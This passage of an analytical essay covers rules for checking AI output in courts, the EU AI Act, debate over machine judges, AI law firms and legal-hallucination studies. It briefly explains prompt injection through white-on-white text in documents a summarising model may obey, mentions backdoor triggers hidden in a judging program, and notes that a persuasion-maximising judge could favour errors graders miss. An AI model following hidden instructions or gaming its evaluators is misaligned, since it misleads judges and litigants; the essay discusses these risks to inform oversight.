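The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, came to a similar conclusion in October 2026. Its working group was led by Sir Colin Birss, who had once put a ChatGPT summary in a judgment. The group saw no general need for lawyers to declare that AI helped with a document, because the lawyer's name on the document already shows who takes professional responsibility for it.

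Witnesses would face a stricter rule, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). A person giving evidence about what happened would have to declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statement. Experts would make a similar declaration, with enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. The council wants witnesses to give evidence in their own words. Checking a statement can't ensure this, because a model could draft one that is accurate in every detail but that the witness would never have given. These recommendations need a practice direction from the Civil Procedure Rule Committee before they bind anyone.

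### What courts ask of judges

Official guidance gives judges less freedom than lawyers. In July 2025, a task force of the American federal judiciary issued interim guidance for all federal judges and their staff, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI produces, take extreme care with novel legal questions, and not delegate decisions to AI. Both users and those who approve the use of AI are accountable for the work.

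Much of this is advice, and local courts can decide which tasks to allow. In MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Judge Rodriguez, who tested an AI tool on his own voting-rights trial, describes 94 federal districts improvising without common standards. New York's interim policy for state judges and court staff took effect in October 2025. CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* summarises the policy's principle, which is that AI may support human judgment but never replace it.

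England and Wales has more detailed guidance in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Judges must check information from an AI tool before relying on it, must read the underlying documents themselves, and are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. The guidance lists summaries and administrative work as potentially useful. It recommends against using AI for research that the judge can't verify independently, and against using it for legal analysis, on the grounds that public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning. That judgment was about the chatbots of October 2025 and is probably more out of date than the rest of the guidance.

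A better reason for the duty to read the documents is that people can hide instructions to a model in them, using white text on a white background. A model that summarises such a document may follow the hidden instructions, and a judge who reads only the summary has no sign that anything is wrong. A judge who also reads the original won't see the white text, but she can notice that the summary doesn't match what she has read.

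The judiciary confirmed in October 2026 that this guidance was still its latest. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds rules on how courts adopt and test the tools. Scottish Legal News reports in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* that judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off, and that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI material. The courts began with lower-risk uses such as transcription and chronologies, and in trials they assessed how much human checking the output needed.

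The statement also prohibits AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. This reserves the decision for people, which goes further than the risk of error can justify. If mistakes were the only concern, the ban should end once models made fewer of them than judges do, but the judiciary has attached no such condition. Courts seem to have combined the practical case for checking models with the principled view that judgment belongs to people, without explaining how much weight they give to each.

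UNESCO's guidelines for courts also call for human oversight. They are not binding, so they probably matter most to judiciaries that have no guidance of their own.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties mainly on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts (European Union, 2024). Article 14 requires the builder of such a system to make human oversight possible. A court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

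Lawyers' own tools probably fall outside this entry. The European Commission published its interpretation for consultation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the draft excludes systems that lawyers use because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. Another firm, ADVANT Nctm, points out that the guidelines have no legal force, though they are the main aid to reading the Act's categories.

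The same program could thus be high-risk when a judge uses it but not subject to these duties when a law firm does. This is defensible for litigation, because a judge's ruling binds the parties, while a lawyer's argument still has to withstand scrutiny from an opponent and a judge. It is harder to defend for contracts and private advice, which a critical reader may never see.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Legislators said that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess and supervise the systems. A system already in use by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without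 such a change. A court could therefore keep using an older system without these safeguards for more than two and a half years after the duties begin.

The amendments did not change the text of *Article 14* or the justice entry, but they weakened a related duty. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Under the new wording, organisations must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Legislators made the change to reduce the burden on small companies. It still seems odd in a law that relies on people to notice when a system is wrong, although the Act still separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

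### Advice with no professional behind it

All these rules work best when a professional or an official can do the checking, but the driver might contest her fine alone, with help from a chatbot. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary acknowledge in their guidance that a chatbot may be some litigants' only source of advice, and that such litigants rarely have the skills to verify that advice. Judges who suspect that a litigant has used a chatbot should ask what checks she made and tell her that she is responsible for what she puts to the court.

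Florida's rule likewise makes a litigant without a lawyer vouch for her citations as a lawyer would. This is fair to her opponent and to the court, since a false citation wastes their time whoever files it. But under the argument from error, lawyers have the duty to check because they can recognise mistakes that their clients can't, and this litigant has no lawyer to pass the duty to. She may be able to find out online whether a case exists, but working out whether it helps her is much harder. The Civil Justice Council's working group had no mandate to consider such litigants. Legal Futures reports that the group recommended urgent work on the subject after respondents to its consultation asked for guidance.

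If she asks the chatbot whether she ought to speed, no comparable regime applies. The law firm PLMJ lists the areas that Annex III covers, which include biometrics, education, policing and the administration of justice, but not moral advice. General consumer law may still apply to the company that runs the chatbot. But no licensed adviser is responsible for the answer, and no professional body could discipline one for getting it wrong.

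Most human moral advice is also unlicensed, and few people would want the state to license their friends. But a friend usually knows the person asking and has to face her afterwards. A friend also advises only a few people, while a popular chatbot answers millions, so one flaw in its training can affect many decisions. The person at risk may be someone who never sees the conversation, such as a child near the school.

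In some respects, then, the argument from error applies more strongly to moral advice than to law, because no opponent or appeal court is likely to catch a mistake. But checking is also harder, because the driver has no traffic code to consult and can only compare the answer with her own analysis, which may be what she wanted help with. A regulator would face the deeper problem of defining bad moral advice when thoughtful people disagree. Goodman reports a warning by Pope Leo XIV that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people determine its morality. The Pope was writing about concentrated power over the technology, but a licensing board for moral advice would raise the same concern. Copying the legal regime would therefore be a poor way to oversee moral advice.

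### Whether checking cancels the time saved

A duty to check everything could use up the time a model saves. Suppose a lawyer needs twelve hours to research and write a filing with 30 citations. With a model, the draft takes one hour. If the lawyer then spends twenty minutes reading each cited case, checking takes another ten hours, and the model has saved only one. A judge in England may save even less time with a summary, because she has to read the underlying documents anyway, although the summary may help her find her way through them.

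Supporters of checking can reply that some citations need less checking than others. The lawyer could spend three minutes on each citation, confirming that the case exists and that any quotation matches, and then read in full the six cases the argument depends on. That takes three and a half hours, which brings the total for the filing, including the draft, to four and a half hours instead of twelve. The other 24 cases are real but might not support the points they are cited for. Most lawyers would probably accept that risk for a proposition that nobody disputes.

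Existing rules already grade the work in this way. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempts spell checking and transcription from any declaration. Federal judges in the United States should take most care with new legal questions, and the AI Act treats a keyword search of case law more lightly than a tool that drafts judgments. Better tools can also make checking easier, for example by linking each statement to its source. Michael Kennedy, head of research and development at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that the firm requires anyone who passes on AI-assisted work to say so, to confirm that they have checked it and to be able to provide the sources. This policy should save the next reader some of the work of tracing each claim.

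Grading tasks by risk has a weakness, because someone has to estimate the risk before knowing where the errors are. Transcription counts as low-risk, yet a transcript that drops the word "not" from a witness's answer could decide a case. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to catch a mistake later, as well as how serious the mistake is. A minor clause in a contract may deserve a closer check than a major claim in a filing if nobody else will read the clause until the parties are in dispute.

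The person who decides how much to check may also have an incentive to check too little. A lawyer who checks less saves time, while the client, the opponent or the court bears the consequences of any error that gets through. The UNC Law Library infers from Florida's new rule that sorting out false citations has become a burden on court staff. Making the signer liable to sanctions is sensible because the person who could have prevented the error then bears some of the consequences. But sanctions deter only if someone is likely to notice the error, and the known cases are those in which a lawyer or litigant was caught. Sanctions are therefore weakest for contracts and private advice, where nobody is looking for errors.

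## The view that models should be relied on more

Requiring human review of every output limits how many people get help, because reviewers are scarce. Some lawyers, regulators and companies conclude that courts and clients should rely on models more. They think supporters of mandatory review compare models with a careful professional who has hours to spend on each case. A driver who contests a fine is more likely to face a busy court without a lawyer than to get that kind of attention, and another judge might have treated the same facts differently.

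The strong version of this view would let models decide cases without a person approving each decision. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, is its best-known defender, and Huq comes close to this position when he prefers a well-calibrated machine decision to a right to human review. The moderate version would keep people answerable for the results but lighten review where little is at stake. Stanford Law School's *AI and Access to Justice* takes a similar approach. It discusses tools that could safely review files or interview clients, and how legal teams could reorganise their services around them to reach more people.

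### Volokh's test for a machine judge

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that a decision-maker should be judged by the quality of its opinions, regardless of how it produces them. He thinks hospitals should use a program that diagnoses illness reliably, whether or not people call it intelligent, and he thinks the same of a program that writes good judicial opinions. No program could write such opinions at the time. He presents the argument as a thought experiment, and it depends entirely on the software passing a test.

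He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. John Henry beat the drill, but the railway couldn't hire a whole team of workers as good as him, so the drill only had to beat ordinary workers. A machine replacing a trial judge would likewise have to match the average trial judge, while a machine considered for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges. Researchers have since made similar comparisons between GPT-5 and federal judges, and between other models and law professors.

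Volokh's panel of retired judges would grade opinions by whether they persuade. He prefers this to grading them as correct or wise because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert may find several outcomes defensible. An AI judge could be built around the same criterion. For each possible result, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can and estimates how persuasive that opinion is, then adopts the result with the highest score. In the speeding case, it would write the best opinions it could for upholding and for cancelling the fine, and issue the one it expected the panel to find more convincing. Volokh infers that once a program can write good briefs for either side, turning it into a judge is a small step.

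Questions of fact need a different test, because an opinion can be persuasive about events that never happened. Volokh would show the program and human judges recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later.

Volokh would first have a program draft opinions for a judge. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the program also passed the test, he would promote it to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. One thorough evaluation would then replace the review of each piece of work. He wants to remove the human judge rather than keep her as a checker, because she may favour a friend's client or someone who donated to her election campaign. Programs can be biased too, but testers can check a program in a way they can't check a judge, by giving it the same case twice with only the defendant's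 race changed and erasing the first version from its memory in between.

Volokh accepts that the United States would probably have to amend its constitution first. He would also allow a council of people to review the most contested questions, such as abortion, and leave the rest to machines.

### Whether good opinions are enough

In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) question whether a machine can follow rules at all. They argue that following a rule means taking part in the social practices that give it meaning, and that a machine has no upbringing or shared history through which to join them. Volokh answers with two imaginary judges. Hal applies programmed rules of law, while Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. On mercy, he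 similarly argues that a defendant needs a compassionate judgment, and that it does not matter whether the judge feels compassion.

This is persuasive if a good opinion is all that people want from a court. Anyone who accepts the arguments from answerability or reason-giving wants something more, which a blind comparison of texts can't measure. Volokh concedes that a machine's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its decision, but replies that human judges often can't tell why they reached a decision either, and explain it afterwards. He is probably right about judges, but a wrong process can also cause wrong results later. Judge Rodriguez suspected that his AI tool had picked the right legal test only because the side favouring it had filed more briefs. A panel that read the draft would have given the tool credit for the choice, and would have found the fault only if another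 case in the comparison had more briefs favouring the wrong test.

Using persuasion as the criterion can also reward errors. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of listening to advocates, and asks how they could call a program a bad judge if its opinions keep persuading them. They could do so if they later learned that it had persuaded them of things that were false. A program that picks the opinion it expects to be most persuasive will tend to favour any kind of error that the panel usually misses. Giving the panel time and sources to check each opinion would reduce this risk but make the test expensive.

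The number of test cases also matters. A program that decided 26% of cases wrongly would still have about a 5% chance of getting ten out of ten right, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A program with a 3% error rate would have about the same chance of a perfect score on a hundred cases, and if it then decided 100,000 fines a year, it would get about 3,000 wrong. Human judges may do worse, and Volokh is right to insist on the comparison. But their mistakes vary from one judge to the next, whereas a program may repeat the same mistake in every similar case until someone notices. Correcting the program may then fix the mistake in all later cases, which is much harder to do with a thousand judges.

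Volokh worries most about security. Someone could break into the program, or a designer could hide a trigger in it that makes it favour a particular company. He is less worried about public hostility, because people got used to in vitro fertilisation, which rose in approval from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978 in American polls.

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) argue that machine judging would change what lawyers and the public value in a court, most of all in criminal justice and appeals, where people now expect discretionary moral judgment. A test at a single moment would miss this change. If they are right, the panel's standards could shift too, and later panels might not notice what had been lost. They also expect machine judging to make the law more alienating and harder to understand. Dividing the work between people and machines, as Volokh's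 council would, also has difficulties, and they place more hope in governments shaping the market for such systems.

### When the alternative is no help

The main argument for the moderate version is that many people face legal problems alone. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests for lack of resources. Among people who hadn't sought help with at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Courts also decide many debt cases by default because the defendant never responds, and an audit of default judgments in Los Angeles provides evidence about how well people check these judgments.

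For someone in this position, a rule that a lawyer must review a model's advice may mean getting no advice. The argument is stronger where there are few lawyers. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *A Bridge or Substitute for Justice* (2026) describes BarefootLaw, a Ugandan organisation that is trying to bring legal help to remote communities.

Whether unchecked advice is better than none depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm the errors do. Imagine a legal aid office where 1,000 people seek advice each month and lawyers have 100 hours to check answers. Suppose a model gives 80% of these people sound advice and misleads the rest, and a lawyer needs half an hour to check an answer and correct any errors. If the office has to check everything, 200 people get sound advice and 800 get nothing. If it checks 200 answers and releases the others unchecked, another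 640 people get sound advice and 160 get bad advice. Releasing the unchecked answers does more good than harm unless bad advice does, on average, at least four times as much harm as sound advice does good.

That ratio varies with the problem. A tenant can usually rewrite a clumsy letter about her deposit. But if a model gives her the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice, she could lose her home, when she might otherwise have asked the court office. The argument therefore supports releasing answers about deposits more readily than answers about evictions. It also assumes that most of these people would otherwise get no help, so it is weaker for anyone who would have found a competent adviser.

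In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) question the common assumption that high scores on legal tests show that models can improve access to justice. A test question usually supplies the facts and asks for the law, whereas a person without a lawyer has to work out which facts matter, find the right form and file it on time.

### Explaining the law and finding local help

A November 2026 evaluation, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), came closer to the situation of someone looking for help. The testing company Vals AI worked with NextLadder Ventures to evaluate 23 AI models. They developed 504 scenarios with legal aid experts, covering civil problems under the law of six American states. They used 252 for the published results and kept the rest for private validation. GPT-5 played the person with the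 problem. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated grader scored each conversation against expert-written rubrics.

Models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court's self-help centre. Of the 23 systems, 21 gave a national directory in at least 70% of their final answers, which can leave users to work out which listed organisation covers their area. Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, but its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error. No model reached the 80% threshold that Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

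The weak referrals are a particular problem for the moderate version, which relies on models to send difficult cases to people. They may be among the easier failings to fix, since a product could include an up-to-date list of services by area. The explanation scores need more careful reading, because meeting 85% of the criteria doesn't mean giving 85% of people correct advice. The missing points could be trivial or could include the deadline. GPT-5 may also describe a problem more clearly than a frightened tenant would.

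Supporters of greater reliance could object that the 80% threshold is the wrong comparison. It measures models against what experts think a good answer contains, and an overstretched advice line might not reach it either. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes a separate study of legal research that used lawyers as a control group. A similar comparison with legal aid staff would test this view better.

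Cost is already a strong argument for relying on models more. In Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), a test of 262 questions on American immigration law, the best model in October scored 75.44%, taking about seven minutes and costing $2.11 per question. Few people could consult a lawyer for that price, although a single mistake in an immigration case can be disastrous.

### The English law firm

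In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a firm that provides its legal services through AI. The firm helps people and businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The regulator's chief executive, Paul Philip, said that with so many people struggling to get legal services, "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on useful innovations.

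A year later, one of its clients won at trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, was owed £7,000 in fees. After a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed the counterclaim. The hearing included several witnesses and extensive cross-examination, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026).

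Software did most of the work before the trial. The Law Gazette reports that Taquidir used it to write letters demanding payment, start the claim and contest the counterclaim. It also prepared the trial documents, including witness statements, without a human lawyer. Shortly before the hearing, the AI law firm hired a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who argued the case. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) reports that Taquidir paid about £400 for the service, while the other side paid for a solicitor and a barrister.

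One win is weak evidence of quality, because her claim may have been strong. The firm's wider record is more relevant to access to justice. In about thirteen months it handled more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, or roughly £800 a claim. Almost all the claims settled before a hearing. Many people would give up on a debt of that size if they had to pay a solicitor to pursue it.

The arrangement is also more cautious than headlines about a robot's victory suggest. The software takes a step only if the client approves it, and named solicitors answer for everything it produces. The regulator limited what the tool can do. Legal Era reports that the system can't propose case law, which the SRA considered a high-risk area for language models, and that the firm said it wouldn't advise on the merits of a claim. Those limits prevent some of the errors that a client would be least able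 to catch.

Witness statements are harder to reconcile with the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration that AI did not shape a witness's evidence. If small claims also required that declaration, the firm might have to leave clients to write their own statements, which some would find difficult.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Volokh thought arbitration would be a good place to try machine judges, because businesses might accept a cheaper and faster decision long before the public would accept one in a criminal court. The largest experiment so far is much more cautious than the one he had in mind. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool for two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing. The National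 Law Review reports a limit of $25,000 per claim.

The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The tool first summarises each side's documents, and the parties correct or confirm its summary. The tool then analyses the issues and drafts a recommended award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and the parties' comments, revises the draft if necessary, and issues the award. The arbitrator is thus a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The parties can also correct a misunderstanding of their case before anyone decides it, which most litigants never get to do.

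Both parties have to agree to use the tool, either in advance or once a dispute has arisen, which is one reason it had produced no awards by March 2026, as Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports. The savings the association had advertised by then were therefore forecasts, and they are hard to reconcile. The association claimed that cases would take 20% to 25% less time, but Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the association's estimate that they would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of at least 40%.

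Even when the arbitrator is human, the losing party may question whether the arbitrator made the decision. Bloomberg Government describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first case in which a party asked a court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job. The answer may depend on how much work the arbitrator does on the draft.

The association expects to extend the tool to disputes between insurers and healthcare providers, and eventually to consumer and employment cases. Consent would then carry less weight. Two building companies can compare the options and refuse, but consumers often accept an arbitration clause in standard terms they never read. Volokh suggests that consumer and business groups could agree on test cases and the results they would accept, and endorse a machine arbitrator only if it reached those results. That would give consumers some protection against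 a biased arbitrator, but a consumer who wanted a person to decide her case would still need a way to opt out.

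## How often models get the law wrong

Arguments for checking models' work and for relying on models more both depend on how often models are wrong. Invented court cases get most of the attention because they are easy to prove fake and embarrass the lawyers who cite them. They may no longer be the most important errors, since a model can also cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, or find the right rule and apply it badly.

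### Why a model invents a case

An American case citation gives the parties' names, the volume and page of a law report, the court and the year. The format is strict, so a model that has seen thousands of citations can easily produce one that looks right. Whether the case exists is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. If the driver's lawyer asks for a decision that excused a speeding motorist and the model has learned of none, the most probable continuation may still be text in the form of a citation.

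If this explanation is right, models should do worse with court decisions than with statutes, because legal texts quote the main codes constantly but mention most decisions rarely. Evidence from Japan fits this prediction. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had a law graduate check every statute and precedent that three models mentioned in 189 exam answers. The graduate found that 14.8% of the 2,575 references to statutes were false, compared with 66.9% of the 441 references to precedents.

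The three models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all released by early 2025, so these rates describe older models. A count of false citations is also a poor guide to a model's usefulness, because a model that cites fewer authorities has fewer chances to get one wrong. When the models in the study had only the exam question to work from, o3 made 681 references, 236 of them false, while GPT-4o made 103, 12 of them false. Yet o3's essays scored almost twice as high.

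The best-known invented cases come from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, and their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these, the claimant's lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record. *Mata* is out of date as evidence about models, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 is several generations old and many products now search for sources before they answer.

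### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval reduces invention because the model can copy citations from the retrieved documents. It also creates new ways to fail, which *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) separates into three kinds. The model may add something that the retrieved passages don't support. The search may miss the relevant passage, so an answer faithful to the retrieved passages is wrong. Or the search may find the right passage and the model may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

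To measure each kind of failure, they wrote 100 questions on the criminal law of the Australian state of Victoria. They split an official manual into 4,876 passages, based each question on one passage, and worded it as differently from that passage as they could. They then tested all six pairings of three search models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. On average, Gemini made unsupported statements in 5.7% of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 11.3%. These figures include answers that happened to be correct, because a lawyer can't rely on a statement she can't trace to a source.

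The quality of the search mattered more than the choice of language model. The best search model found the intended passage for 86% of questions, and the other two found it for about half. On average, 94% of answers were correct with the best search model and about 75% with the others. GPT-5.2 made unsupported statements in 3% of answers with the best search model and in up to 18% with the others. Butler and Butler infer that a model is less likely to invent something when it has relevant text to work from.

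The researchers have a commercial interest in that finding because their company, Isaacus, makes the winning search model. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own, although their internal review found its grading 99% accurate. They used a basic retrieval system with default settings, so a carefully built product might do better.

The most widely cited figures on retrieval come from an older study, *Hallucination Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), which tested leading AI legal research tools. The UNC Law Library gives its result as hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The result mattered at the time because vendors had claimed that access to a legal database would prevent hallucinations. The difference between these rates and the newer ones does not measure progress, because the two studies used different questions, bodies of law and definitions of error.

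Professional tools still produce false citations that reach court. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that didn't exist. Charlotin reports that the court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a research service, and refused to punish it. A lawyer who checks a citation in the service that supplied it may therefore miss the error.

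### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about AI-generated errors in April 2025. A month later, his database held 116 cases from 12 countries (Willison, 2025). In late December it held about 712, with around 90% of the decisions written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The total reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026 (Vaquill) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

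The total can grow like this even if models are becoming more reliable, because it also depends on how many people use AI and how often somebody notices the errors. An entry normally requires a court to find, or at least imply, that someone relied on invented material. Suppose that people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those, which produces 500 decisions. If use quadruples the next year, the error rate halves and courts notice 80%, there will be 1,600 decisions, more than three times as many, even though models make the error half as often.

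AI use has certainly grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting AI errors, because they now know what to look for. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for checking citations against court records, and Charlotin offers an automated checker.

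The database also contains little information about which models fail. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Some of the errors may come from free or outdated products. Another 885 American entries concern people representing themselves, who may not have access to the databases that lawyers use to check a case.

The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. His judgment deserves some weight because he offers a citation checker and so has more to gain from alarm.

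The fall may still be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps adding older cases. The four quarterly figures sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database listed only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so he has since found roughly 230 more. If later additions raised the third-quarter figure by 25%, it would exceed the current first-quarter figure. Better models are a plausible cause of a decline, but its size won't be clear for some months.

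Other trackers use different criteria. The barrister Matthew Lee counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and his British total reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

As invented cases become rarer, the errors that remain may be harder to detect. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes an American lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He deleted the quotation marks but left an inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. The cases he cited were real, so a program that only checks whether a case exists would not have detected the errors. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

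### Short questions with known answers

Measuring how often models answer legal questions correctly requires a fixed set of questions with known answers, which court decisions about false citations don't provide. Vals AI has compared 149 models on one such set, *LegalBench*. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56% of answers correct, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%.

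The full set contains 162 tasks, and many are simpler than the name suggests. One question is whether a contract clause grants a licence to the licensee's affiliates, and another is whether a contract between two pharmaceutical companies includes a right of first refusal. Butler and Butler complain that the vast majority of the material is relatively trivial yes-or-no classification. They were promoting a rival test, but their examples support the complaint. Reading a clause correctly is useful, and lawyers who review contracts do a lot of it, but it is a small part of advising the driver, who needs someone to find the relevant law and apply it to her facts.

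A score of 88.56% is also hard to interpret on its own. Someone guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The ranking includes no score for lawyers, so it can't show whether models are better or worse than lawyers at these tasks.

The ranking shows that progress on the test has slowed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 86.02%, only two and a half points below the current leader. About four points separate the first model from the thirtieth. The remaining questions could be very difficult, or some of the official answers could be wrong or debatable. Either way, the test is now little help in choosing between leading models. Price may be a better guide for this kind of work. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 87.26% and costs less than a sixth as much as Claude Fable 5 for the same amount of text.

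### Models compared with lawyers

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study of legal research published in October 2025, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three AI products built for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions on American law, with reference answers. The lawyers, who came from an American firm, had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and suitability for colleagues or clients for 10%.

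The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT's answers were about as accurate as the specialist products', at 80%. The specialist products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which suggests that access to legal databases helped them support their answers more than it helped them get them right.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes this to their advantage on questions that required understanding context or using judgment to combine sources. Nearly everyone struggled with the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction, where scores averaged 14 points lower than on the rest. The lawyers also received fewer scores of zero. They tended to give short, direct answers, which lost marks when they left out something in the reference answer. Part of the AI products' lead may therefore come from writing longer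 answers, which a busy client would not necessarily prefer.

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. These figures imply an overall gap of about 21 points, but the actual gap is between 5 and 9. The margins may come from a different comparison than they appear to, so the overall scores are safer evidence.

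Commercial interests may also have affected which products appear. At least one of the participating companies is a Vals AI customer, and every company could withdraw its product before publication. Some vendors had signed up for legal research in an earlier study but chose not to join this one. The study therefore covers only products whose makers were willing to have the results published, and other legal AI products may not do as well. However, the products date from July 2025, so the results probably understate what the best current systems can do.

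*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, asked sixteen law professors to write 40 questions that contracts students might ask, and then answer them. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to a Reuters report in beSpacific under the same title. The professors made 2,918 comparisons between human and AI answers without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time on average. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to a student, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

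It was important to hide which answers came from a machine, because professors who knew might have marked those answers down. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students judged documents more correct when they were labeled as written by a person.

Many of the questions had no single right answer. Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor who took part, explains in Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* that two opposing legal arguments can both be good. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could meet the standard that lawyers use to judge such arguments. The models did about as well as the best professor in the group, so on this evidence they can, at least for short explanations.

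The professors' preferences are still weaker evidence of accuracy than checking the answers would be. They chose what would help a student, so they may have favored a clear and complete explanation over a terse one that was equally correct. The models' lower rate of harmful answers suggests that style was not the only reason they were preferred. But textbooks cover basic contract law thoroughly, and a student's question about doctrine requires less investigation than a client's problem, so a professor who would trust a model to explain the defence of necessity to a class might reasonably want to check its advice to the driver.

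### A rule with three exceptions
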